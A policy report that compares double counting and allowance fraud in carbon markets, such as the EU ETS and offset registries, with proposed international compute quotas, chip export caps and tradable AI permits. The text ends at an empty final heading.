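# Double Counting and Allowance Fraud: What Carbon Markets Show About International Compute Quotas

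## How caps, allowances, credits and registries work

In a carbon market, a government decides how many tonnes of greenhouse gas a group of power plants and factories may emit in a period, issues that number of permits, and requires each company to hand in one permit for every tonne it emits. Companies can trade the permits. The European Union has run such a market, the Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), since 2005. Some researchers have proposed similar limits on computing power, or "compute", the work that specialised chips do when they train and run artificial intelligence. A compute quota would allot each country or company a share of that work. No international compute quota is in force as of December 2026, so claims about how one would fail are inferences, and much of the evidence for them comes from carbon markets.

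Carbon markets have suffered from double counting and fraud. Double counting happens when one permit, or one cut in emissions, counts more than once towards emissions limits. Fraud includes stealing permits, evading tax and claiming cuts that never happened. How much harm each does depends on which part of the system it damages.

### Caps and allowances

The cap is the total amount of an activity that a regime permits in a period. According to the European Commission, the EU ETS cap falls every year, and regulators divide it into allowances, each of which gives the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. Governments auction most allowances and give some away. Companies can sell spare allowances or keep them for a later year, and companies that need more have to buy them. Trading moves allowances between companies without changing the total.

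A cap reduces emissions only if it is lower than what companies would have emitted anyway. In the pilot phase of the EU's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, officials had no reliable emissions data, so they set the caps from estimates and issued more allowances than companies needed. Companies could not carry the surplus into the next phase, and the price fell to zero in 2007. This did not require any cheating. For 2008 to 2012, regulators used verified emissions data from the pilot to set a lower cap, but the economic crisis cut emissions more than they had expected and left another large surplus.

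### Offset credits and their baselines

Allowances divide up a fixed total, while offset credits add to it. Schneider, Kollmuss and Lazarus (2014), in *Addressing the risk of double counting emission reductions under the UNFCCC*, distinguish allowances, which are backed by a cap, from credits, which are backed by a reduction measured against a baseline. The baseline is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project.

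Suppose the owner of a landfill that no cap covers installs equipment to capture methane, and emissions come to 40 tonnes against a baseline of 50. The owner receives ten credits and sells them to a factory under the cap, which may then emit ten tonnes more than its allowances cover. The landfill's reduction offsets the factory's extra ten tonnes, so total emissions don't rise.

That holds only if the baseline is right. Suppose a local law would have forced the owner to capture most of the gas anyway, so that emissions would have been 42 tonnes without any credits. The project then saved only two tonnes, and the factory's other eight are extra pollution. Most of the credited reduction lacks additionality, meaning that it would have happened without the income from credits. Schneider, Healy and colleagues (2020), in *What makes a high-quality carbon credit?*, call assessing additionality inherently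 uncertain, because it rests on unobservable scenarios and on assumptions about such things as future fuel prices.

A scheme that uses only credits has no overall cap. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which proposes tradable "AI Allowances" for computing, notes that in pollution credit programmes each company gets a baseline, the number of possible credits is unlimited, and total emissions can rise as the economy grows.

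### Registries, verification and surrender

An allowance exists only as an entry in a registry, the electronic ledger that records who holds each unit and when it is used up. The European Commission's *About the Union Registry* compares the EU's registry to a bank's record of its customers and their money. A single Union Registry replaced the separate national ones in 2012. Under the registry rules, published on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, the administrator gives each allowance a unique identification code when it is created. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/1122* (2019), a separate database, the European Union Transaction Log, [checks and records every transaction].

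A public authority approves each operator's monitoring plan before the year begins. The operator measures its emissions, has an independent verifier check its report, and submits the report by 31 March of the following year. By 30 September, according to the European Commission, it must surrender (hand in) allowances to cover the reported emissions. Surrendered allowances move into a deletion account, and the registry rules forbid anyone to surrender them again. An operator that surrendered allowances by mistake has ten working days to request a reversal, which the registry accepts only if no operator falls short as a result.

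The registry checks compliance by subtracting an operator's verified emissions from the allowances the operator has surrendered. Both totals cover the whole trading period, so a shortfall in one year still counts after that year ends. From 2008 to 2012, operators also paid a penalty of €100 for each missing tonne. If an operator's verified emissions figure has not arrived by 1 April, the registry blocks the operator's account.

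All of this depends on the emissions report, and the operator chooses and pays the person who checks it. The European Commission's *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2022), a guide for operators, lists the safeguards against that conflict of interest. A national body accredits verifiers and sends its own staff to watch some of them at work. Verifiers normally have to visit the site. A lead auditor who has checked the same installation for five years running cannot check it again for three years. Verifiers may not hold allowances themselves. If a verifier cannot approve a report, the authority makes a conservative estimate of the emissions, so that the operator does not save money by submitting a bad report.

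### Computing power as the thing counted

A compute quota would need a standard unit, as carbon markets have the tonne. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect it, suppliers can deny it to a user, and regulators can measure it. AI chips are physical objects that companies mount in servers, connect into clusters and house in data centres.

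The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is the number of such operations it can perform per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates chips in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the speed of Nvidia's H100, which it puts at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A chip-hour is one chip used for one hour, and an H100 can perform at most about 7 × 10^18 operations in that time. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. At the H100's peak rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for just under six days. Real runs take longer because chips rarely sustain their peak rate.

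AI developers use chips mainly for training, which builds a model from large amounts of data, and for inference, which runs a model to produce answers for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and finds that the company split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other. A cap on training alone would have left out about half of that activity. The two uses are also becoming harder to separate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers now run existing models to generate training data for new ones, which is technically inference but serves training.

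### Four links that make a cap hold

A cap holds when four statements are all true:

1. True use is no more than measured use.
2. Measured use is no more than the units surrendered.
3. The units surrendered are no more than the units validly issued, each counted once.
4. The units issued are no more than the cap.

Together they guarantee that true use stays within the cap. If one gives way, the guarantee goes, however sound the other three are.

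Suppose a cap of 100 tonnes covers three participants, which could be companies or countries. A receives 40 allowances, B 35 and C 25. A emits 30 tonnes, and B and C emit 35 each. A sells its ten spare allowances to C. True emissions, measured emissions, surrendered units, issued units and the cap all equal 100.

Emissions can now exceed the cap by ten tonnes in several ways. B may emit 45 tonnes and report only 35, run a plant that no regulator knows about, or report all 45 and surrender only 35 allowances. In reuse, a registry fault puts C's ten used allowances back on the market, where B buys them and surrenders them again. In double claiming, A sells its ten allowances to C but still counts them as its own and emits 40 tonnes. In double issuance, the authority issues ten of B's allowances twice. Invented credits have the same effect, since they let B emit ten more tonnes with no reduction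 anywhere else.

| What goes wrong | True use | Measured use | Units surrendered or counted | Units issued | Cap | Link broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| False report or hidden plant | 110 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Too few units surrendered | 110 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Reuse or double claiming | 110 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
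| Double issuance or invented credits | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 4 |
| Theft or tax fraud | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |

True use is 110 in every failure that breaks a link, but where an auditor would find the gap depends on the failure. Double issuance leaves the operators' own books in order, so an auditor can detect it only by comparing issued units with the cap. If a plant is hidden, the whole registry is in order and only physical measurement can reveal the gap.

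Genuine offset credits change the fourth link, because the units issued may then exceed the cap by up to the amount of real reductions made outside it. The EU's accounts show how much can depend on credits being genuine. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) reports a supply of 20.59 billion units and 19.57 billion tonnes of verified emissions since 2013, which leaves 1.02 billion allowances in circulation. The supply includes 497 million international credits that installations used for their emissions up to 2020, and the balance carried over from the previous phase reflects about 1.1 billion more. Together these credits exceed the remaining surplus, so the balance looks comfortable partly because the accounts treat each credit as a real tonne saved. The accounts also start from verified emissions, so they cannot test the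 first link.

Theft and tax fraud do not change how many tonnes the allowances cover. If a thief takes A's ten spare allowances and sells them to C, A bears the loss, but the same ten allowances still cover ten tonnes. If a trader collects value added tax on the sale and disappears with it, the treasury bears the loss. But either crime can shut a market. After frauds in 2010 and 2011, the Commission suspended all the national registries until they met minimum security requirements. While trading is shut, a company that is short of allowances cannot buy them, and a long closure near the surrender deadline could weaken the second link.

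### Which way an error pushes

Counting something twice does not always weaken a cap. The effect depends on which side of the ledger the error falls.

Units and reductions are the supply side, and counting one twice makes the supply look larger than it is. Schneider, Kollmuss and Lazarus describe how countries can then appear to meet their climate pledges while total emissions exceed the pledged level. In the example above, counting ten allowances twice let emissions reach 110 tonnes under a cap of 100.

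Double counting has the opposite effect on the demand side, where use is counted. Suppose the cap covers 100 chip-hours, and a cloud company and its customer both declare the same ten. Measured use then exceeds true use by ten, so the participants run out of units after using only 90 chip-hours. The error leaves ten permitted chip-hours unused and treats somebody unfairly, but total use stays within the cap. The error is also likely to be discovered, because whoever pays for the surplus units has a reason to complain.

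Double counting before the cap exists is an exception. If regulators set the cap or share out allowances based on past use, a double count in the historical figures inflates what they hand out. The EU's pilot phase had a similar weakness because it relied on estimates instead of measured emissions.

Once a cap is in force, the demand-side danger is that some use goes uncounted. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and cloud companies also run the two developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI calls it debatable whether the computing used to serve those customers belongs in a developer's total. It includes this computing for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, and estimates that the choice can change a total by around 10 to 25%. A quota that left the question open would encourage cloud companies and developers to assign this computing to each other, so it could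 go uncounted.

Even an honest declaration can understate compute use, because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory and the declaration may leave out the repeats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. A third of the true use is then undeclared, and a registry would not show the difference however carefully it tracked its units.

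## What a compute quota would count

A carbon cap uses one unit, the tonne, for every company it covers. Governments and researchers who want to limit computing power have not settled on a unit. Some count chips, and others count the operations in a training run, the speed of the hardware, or the share of a company's compute that goes into building better AI. A few propose permits that companies could trade. The unit determines what a participant can do without using any quota.

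| Limit | Unit | Holder | Tradable? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped to a country | TPP, or number of chips | A country, or the exporters selling to it | No | How heavily buyers use the chips, and chips their companies use abroad |
| Size of a training run | FLOP | The developer of each run | No | The number of runs |
| Computing speed | FLOP per second | Whoever operates the hardware | No | What the hardware does, and for how long |
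| Share of compute spent on improving AI | Percentage of chip-hours | An AI company | No | Growth in the company's total compute |
| Permits | FLOP or megawatts | Companies above a size threshold | Yes | Depends on how the regulator issues permits |

### Chips shipped to a country

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the US Commerce Department published in January 2025, is the closest any government has come to national compute quotas. It measured chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

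The framework exempted close allies and continued to bar China. Most other countries would have received 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 such chips did not count towards the cap, so thirty buyers each ordering that many could have matched a country's whole allocation. The Commerce Department rescinded the framework in May 2025, before it took effect, so it provides no evidence of how well such a cap would work.

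The limit now in force is a ratio of exports to domestic shipments. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, lets companies apply to sell chips to China if the chips fall below a TPP of 21,000 and a set memory speed. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. For each type of chip, the exporter must show that the total TPP sent to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counting from the chip's first commercial sale. The limit therefore rises with domestic shipments, by one H200 for every two that Nvidia ships to US customers.

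The exporter supplies the evidence for this calculation. An independent laboratory tests a sample of the chips before they leave the United States, but it checks their performance, not the sales figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will routinely confirm parts of each application, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. The calculation counts exported chips and does not separately count licences that exporters hold but have not used.

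*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates how many chips the ratio allows for China. It assumes that Nvidia has sold two million H200s and that 85% went to US customers, which puts the ceiling for China at 850,000. That is 17 times the number of chips that the Diffusion Framework would have allowed a capped country. Adding the AMD chip raises the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, and it could reach 2.3 million if the government also licensed the older chips that the rule covers. CNAS describes the rule as a statement of current policy and not a hard constraint, because the administration can change it or approve exports above the threshold. The US government also collects a quarter of the revenue through a tariff, so it earns more when it permits more exports.

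The first detailed figures on how officials applied the cap came out on 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approved total is almost exactly the ceiling that CNAS had estimated, though CNAS's figure rests on assumed sales and the match may be a coincidence. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau,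 had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Far fewer chips arrived. Kessler told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) puts these shipments at under 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion of data-centre revenue in one quarter. Nvidia says it has now stopped shipping them. One reason is that China also limits the trade. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Chinese authorities were approving imports case by case, and that most of each company's US-licensed chips had to stay outside the mainland.

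So an auditor could reach three very different totals for the same quota in 2026, depending on whether they counted licences, deliveries or chips installed in China. Counting chips by destination also misses those that a country's companies rent elsewhere. The Commerce Department moved to close part of that gap on 16 November, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The rule, which takes effect after 90 days, will require exporters to obtain licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries.

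### The size of a run and the speed of the hardware

Draft international treaties mostly start from the training run instead of the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in four drafts: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre).

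| Draft | Ban on runs above | Monitoring or licensing of runs above | Ban on speeds above | Monitoring or licensing of speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

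The compute thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of 1,000. At peak rates, 1,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in six days, while a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s nearly two months.

A limit of this kind differs from a carbon allowance because a developer cannot use it up. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, a company could train ten models at 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, nine times the threshold in total, without breaking a rule. The regulator would also need to decide when two runs count as one, because a developer could stop training just below the threshold, save the model, and resume later under another name. Scher and colleagues address this with a separate ban on post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP.

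The threshold also becomes outdated. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover the same risk. With each reduction, more developers become able to violate the treaty and enforcement becomes more expensive.

A speed limit caps how much computing can happen at once. A developer limited to 10^19 FLOP per second would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. At 10^20 FLOP per second, the run would take 116 days. A speed limit covers whatever the hardware is doing, so it avoids the argument over whether a workload is training or inference.

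A speed limit needs a precise definition of speed. *AI Cap-and-Trade* rates the H100 at 133.8 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a fifteenth of the chip's 8-bit rating. The figure is lower partly because 16-bit numbers are longer and partly because it leaves out the chip's specialised matrix circuits. A limit of 10^19 FLOP per second would allow about 5,000 H100s by the 8-bit rating and 75,000 by the 16-bit one. TPP is a better unit for this purpose because it removes the dependence on number length. Converting between the units also shows that chip quotas and speed limits count nearly the same thing. The Diffusion Framework's 790 million TPP is about 10^20 8-bit operations per second, the speed at which Aguirre's ban begins. A country with that much hardware running at peak speed could pass Scher's training threshold in under three hours.

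### The share of compute that goes into improving AI

Some recent proposals would limit how a company uses its compute but not its total. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift compute away from "capabilities R&D", the work that makes AI systems more capable. They estimate that capping that work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to build something more durable. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

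The unit is a percentage of chip-hours, converted into H100-equivalents. In one example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D, 19% on serving customers, 4% on systems that check for misuse and 4% on other research, while 7% sits idle. A second version reduces capabilities R&D to 20% and raises serving customers to 51%.

The cap depends on which work counts. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments, producing and filtering training data, training, and the company's internal use of models for any of these. Inference for customers also counts if the company later trains on the answers. They accept that no definition is crisp and that many cases are borderline. A company near its limit would have an incentive to label ambiguous work as safety research, which would lower its measured use without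 changing what its chips do.

A cap on the share of compute used to improve AI also lets that use grow. OpenAI has an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so a 15% cap would allow it to use 255,000. If the company doubled its chips, it could use 510,000 and still comply. Idle chips also raise the limit, because they count toward the total. A cap on shares can slow a company whose compute is growing slowly, but it can't guarantee any particular quantity.

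Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, approach the same problem with minimum shares. One of their options would require a company to devote, for example, at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish all the code and outputs from that 25%, with limited exceptions, so any advance in capabilities would be available to its competitors. Auditors would check whether the company had published the work, which is easier than judging whether it really concerned safety. However, the rule would make public some research that might be dangerous to share.

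### Permits that companies can trade

Tradable permits resemble carbon allowances most closely, and the two published permit schemes count different things. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a cap on the compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period. A regulator would decide which runs qualify and auction permits measured in units of compute. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, lower for those with stronger safeguards, and the developer would need permits equal to its compute times that multiplier. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme, and the auction revenue could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

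The multiplier gives developers a financial reason to invest in safety, but it also means the cap no longer sets a fixed limit on total FLOP. A developer with a multiplier of 0.5 could use permits for 10^26 FLOP to train a model with 2 × 10^26. If evaluators gave every developer 0.5, the same number of permits would cover twice as much computing. A regulator that wanted a firm limit on FLOP could set the lowest multiplier at one, so that developers with poor safeguards would need extra permits but no developer would get a discount.

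Christoph argues that it is better to regulate compute than a model's capabilities because regulators can measure compute independently, while assessing capabilities requires subjective judgement. Risk weights bring some of that judgement back into the unit. Christoph replies that bank regulators manage a similar tension when they weight capital requirements by risk, and that imperfect pricing still works better than none. Christoph also acknowledges open problems in defining a high-stakes run, stopping developers from splitting runs to stay below the threshold, and keeping the monitoring system from becoming a tool for government surveillance of private companies.

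In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi want permits to make AI more energy-efficient and to help smaller companies compete. Their scheme covers only inference for customers, because they think a cap on all AI development would harm research. Companies above a certain size would receive free allowances each year in units of power, such as one megawatt, and could sell the ones they did not need or save them for later. The formula is:

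allocation = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP the company performs. The benchmark is the power the company should need per FLOP (strictly, per FLOP each second, since power is a rate). The assistance factor is normally one. A regulator could raise it to reward clean energy or discourage a company from moving abroad, or lower it to punish past violations.

The formula comes from how carbon markets give free allowances to industry. A steelworks receives allowances based on how much steel it makes and a benchmark for emissions per tonne of steel, so its output is separate from its pollution. For an AI company, the output in the formula is computing, the activity the scheme is meant to reduce. A company that performs more FLOP earns more allowances, and the formula does not fix the total number of allowances.

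That affects the scheme's central mathematical result, a proof that companies would perform fewer FLOP than they do now. In the model, a company's losses from poor performance are 1/x^k, where x is the number of FLOP it uses and k measures how quickly performance improves. Each FLOP costs a, so the company chooses x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Once permits trade at b per FLOP, each FLOP also uses up a permit that the company could have sold. This raises the cost per FLOP to a + b, so the company chooses a smaller x.

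The proof assumes each company's allocation is fixed, but under the formula it rises with output. Suppose each FLOP earns the company allowances for θ FLOPs. The cost of a FLOP is then a + b(1 − θ). A company as efficient as the benchmark, with an assistance factor of one, has θ = 1. The permit price cancels out, and the company uses as much compute as it would without the scheme. A more efficient company has θ above 1 and uses more. With k = 1 and a and b both 0.01, a company uses 10 units without the scheme and 7.1 with a fixed allocation. If its allocation follows its output, it uses 10 units when θ = 1 and 11.2 when θ = 1.2. Basing the allocation on an average of earlier years, as the EU does, weakens this incentive by delaying the reward. A benchmark that falls quickly enough would also push θ below 1 and restore some of the reduction in compute.

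The formula creates a second problem if companies report their own output. For example, two companies, North and South, might each perform 100 units of inference and draw 100 megawatts. The benchmark is one megawatt per unit and the assistance factor is one. If both report honestly, each receives 100 allowances, exactly what it needs.

Now suppose South reports 130 units. It receives 130 allowances, but its electricity meter still shows 100 megawatts, so it can sell 30. North buys them and expands to 130 units. Total computing rises from 200 units to 230, and every megawatt has an allowance. An inspector who compared allowances with electricity bills would find nothing wrong. South would also look like the more efficient company, because it would appear to use only 0.77 megawatts per unit.

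A stricter benchmark would not fix this. If the regulator had set it at the average of the reported figures, 200 megawatts for 230 units, North would have received 87 allowances and South 113. The total would stay at 200, but the honest company would lose allowances because of the false report. To prevent this, the regulator would need to know each company's electricity use and also have evidence of the FLOP performed that did not come from the company.

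### Who wants limits now

The US government restricts other countries' purchases of chips but sets no limit on computing at home. Its officials disagree on how far the restrictions should go. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent opposed further curbs on older Nvidia chips for China, a few days after the Commerce Department had extended its licensing to overseas data centres. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) describes a bill, approved by the committee in January, that would write the H200 rule's security conditions into law.

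China's import controls have a different aim. CNAS suggests that uncertainty about foreign supply sustains demand for domestic producers such as Huawei, and also gave Beijing leverage before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi due in April 2026. Nvidia and AMD say they comply with US export rules, but the 3.4 million chips in the licence applications better indicate how much exporters want to sell.

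The 2026 debate about "pacing" concerns limits on AI developers. In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, which did not commit their employers, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Lifland and colleagues would start with rules for US companies and expand them internationally later. They argue that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. The think tank IFP would have the government identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and encourage companies to shift resources into inference, new applications or other uses only if they crossed a defined threshold.

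## Double issuance: two units for the same thing

Double issuance means creating two or more units for the same permitted amount or the same reduction. Schneider and colleagues (2014) add that it leads to double counting only when somebody uses the extra unit to meet a limit. If a programme spots the mistake and cancels the extra unit before anyone uses it, emissions don't rise.

Double registration means that a project is registered with two crediting programmes, or twice with the same one. According to the 2020 paper by Schneider and colleagues, it becomes double issuance only if one programme issues credits before the other has cancelled its own for the same tonnes. Over-allocation, the EU's problem in its pilot phase, means that the cap is set too high, but each tonne still has only one allowance. In double claiming, the seller and the buyer both count the same unit. An auditor can tell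 double issuance from double claiming by comparing tonnes with units. If a project saves ten tonnes and twenty credits exist, credits have been issued twice. If only ten credits exist but two countries both report the saving as their own, the problem is double claiming.

### How one reduction earns two credits

The 2014 paper sorts the routes by the number of programmes and the number of claimants.

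| Programmes | Claimants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | A developer registers a project twice, or files two monitoring reports with overlapping dates |
| Two | One | A developer registers the same project with two programmes |
| One | Two | The producer and the user of a biofuel run separate projects under the same programme |
| Two | Two | The producer claims under one programme and the user under another |

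A programme can find duplicates in its own records fairly easily. Duplicates across programmes are harder to find because each programme runs its registry independently, as Broekhoff, Patnaik and Conley (2026) point out in a Brookings Institution paper. Climate Action Data Trust (2024) counted about 50 voluntary carbon standards.

More than one party can reasonably claim the same emission reduction. When a company distributes efficient lamps, the household, the company and the lamp manufacturer all help to cut emissions at a power station that none of them owns. A programme that credited all three would issue three units for each tonne of emissions avoided.

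The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the UN scheme that credited projects in developing countries under the Kyoto Protocol, had to avoid crediting both the producer and the consumer of the same biofuel. Its board considered crediting only producers, but a producer can't be sure that customers burn the fuel in place of fossil fuel, and some might use it to make chemicals. Crediting only consumers was impractical because petrol stations sell blended fuel to so many drivers. The board made the consumer the default owner of the credits. A producer could claim them instead by tracking the fuel to its use and ensuring, for example by written contract, that its customers would not claim them too. This prevented double issuance but made small sales expensive to credit.

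The calculations of two projects that look unrelated can also overlap. Efficient cookstoves burn less wood, so a stove project earns credits for the trees left standing. The owner of the nearby forest may earn credits for the same trees. The Carbon Credit Quality Initiative (CCQI, 2024) gave the Gold Standard programme one point out of five on this risk because the programme's rules cover overlapping project areas but not this kind of overlap.

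The CDM solved one such case through its formulas. Fertiliser plants earned credits for cutting nitrous oxide, so biofuel growers who bought fertiliser had to calculate its emissions as if the plants had made no cuts. Only the plants could then benefit from the reduction.

### A wind farm and a capped power plant

The definition is hardest to apply when a credited project cuts emissions that a cap already covers. Suppose a country caps the total emissions of its power plants and factories at 100 tonnes. A new wind farm, outside the cap, cuts the power plants' emissions by ten tonnes and receives ten credits, which it sells to a factory abroad. The power plants have ten spare allowances and sell them to domestic factories, which emit ten tonnes more. The country still emits 100 tonnes, and the foreign factory uses the credits to emit ten tonnes beyond its own limit.

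It is debatable whether this is double issuance. The government issued the allowances for permitted emissions, possibly years before anyone built the wind farm, so nobody issued two units for a reduction in the ordinary sense. The 2014 paper still classes it as double issuance, because a freed allowance and a credit now represent the same tonne, but it reviews the remedies under double claiming. CCQI has a separate category for overlap with mandatory domestic schemes, and lists renewable power among the project types at material risk. Its test for overlap between projects gives wind and hydropower the top score, because no programme is known to also credit the buyers of the electricity or the fossil plants.

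Whatever the units are called, there are 110 of them under a national cap that permits 100 tonnes, and no reduction has taken place outside the cap to justify the extra ten.

The EU responded by making each credit replace an allowance. Its emissions trading directive, as amended in 2004, let member states issue credits for such projects only if someone cancelled an equal number of allowances. The plant's operator had to cancel them if the project cut a capped plant's own emissions, and the government had to if the cut was indirect, as with a wind farm. The European Commission's *Commission Decision 2006/780 on avoiding double counting of greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2006) put this into practice by requiring governments to set allowances aside for these projects in their plans for 2008 to 2012.

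In the example, the government would issue 90 allowances to companies and hold back ten. As the wind farm earned its ten credits, the government would cancel the ten it had held back, and the total would stay at 100. The capped companies bear the cost, because they receive fewer allowances. The government also has to forecast how many credits the projects will earn. By 2014, the standard of the voluntary programme Verra followed the same principle, allowing credits for cuts in capped activities only if an equal number of allowances was cancelled.

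### What has gone wrong, and how often

In one of the best-documented cases, Bermúdez, a journalist at the Latin American Center for Investigative Journalism, found that an Indigenous reservation in the Colombian Amazon, Vuelta del Alivio, belonged to two forest projects under two certifiers. BioCarbon Registry registered the older project in October 2021, and Cercarbono registered the newer one a year later. The reservation covers 408 square kilometres and made up about four-fifths of the newer project. In December 2022 Delta Air Lines bought the newer project's first credits, about 115,000 of them.

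Masbosques, the organisation behind the newer project, put the number of affected credits at 95,292. Fewer tonnes may have been credited twice, because the newer project's credits covered 2018 to 2021, while the credits the older project had sold covered only 2019 and 2020.

Several safeguards failed. The Colombian government's tool for detecting overlaps went offline in August 2022, just before the newer project's approval. Armed groups kept the auditors from reaching the reservation, so they flew over the area instead. The same community leader represented the reservation in both projects. Masbosques says it found no overlap as of April 2021, but the older project did not enter its register until six months later. A developer of the older project noticed the overlap in June 2023, six months after the sale to Delta.

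The reservation left the newer project, and Cercarbono covered the 95,292 credits from its buffer, a reserve of credits that all its projects contribute to as insurance against losses such as fires. Masbosques then bought credits from other projects to refill the buffer. This corrects the double count only if the replacement credits are genuine.

Other cases were deliberate. The United States requires fuel suppliers to use a certain volume of renewable fuel and tracks it with credits called RINs. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), people working with the biodiesel company Washakie bought fuel for which the producers had already claimed RINs, exported it, doctored the transport documents, brought it back as "feedstock", and claimed new RINs for turning it into biodiesel. Washakie's fraudulent RINs, from this and other schemes, sold for about $65 million. The Justice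 Department reported that the owner of Unity Fuels in New Jersey admitted buying fuel from a New York company, blending it, and selling it back so that the same fuel could earn credits repeatedly. Each new RIN had its own number, so a check for repeated numbers would not have detected the fraud.

The broadest evidence for carbon credits comes from maps. *Mapping the market* (Platts, Chang and Hirst) describes the ratings firm BeZero's database of more than 3,000 nature-based projects on over 20 registries. Up to 10% of the projects overlap non-trivially with another. An overlap does not necessarily mean duplicate credits, because only about a third of the projects in the database are registered and active, and two projects on the same land may cover different years or activities. The maps also miss indirect overlaps, such as the one between stoves and forests. BeZero sells access to the database,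 so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

A review by the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which awards a quality label to credits, was more reassuring. Its *Annual Assurance Report 2025* (2026) covered seven programmes and 91.8 million labelled credits, and found no fundamental gaps. ICVCM also opened 13 investigations and was satisfied with the outcome of each. But ICVCM worked from documents, did not check every credit, and found that registry data can be incomplete or take a lot of work to analyse. The seven programmes did not include either certifier in the Colombian case.

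### How well the remedies work

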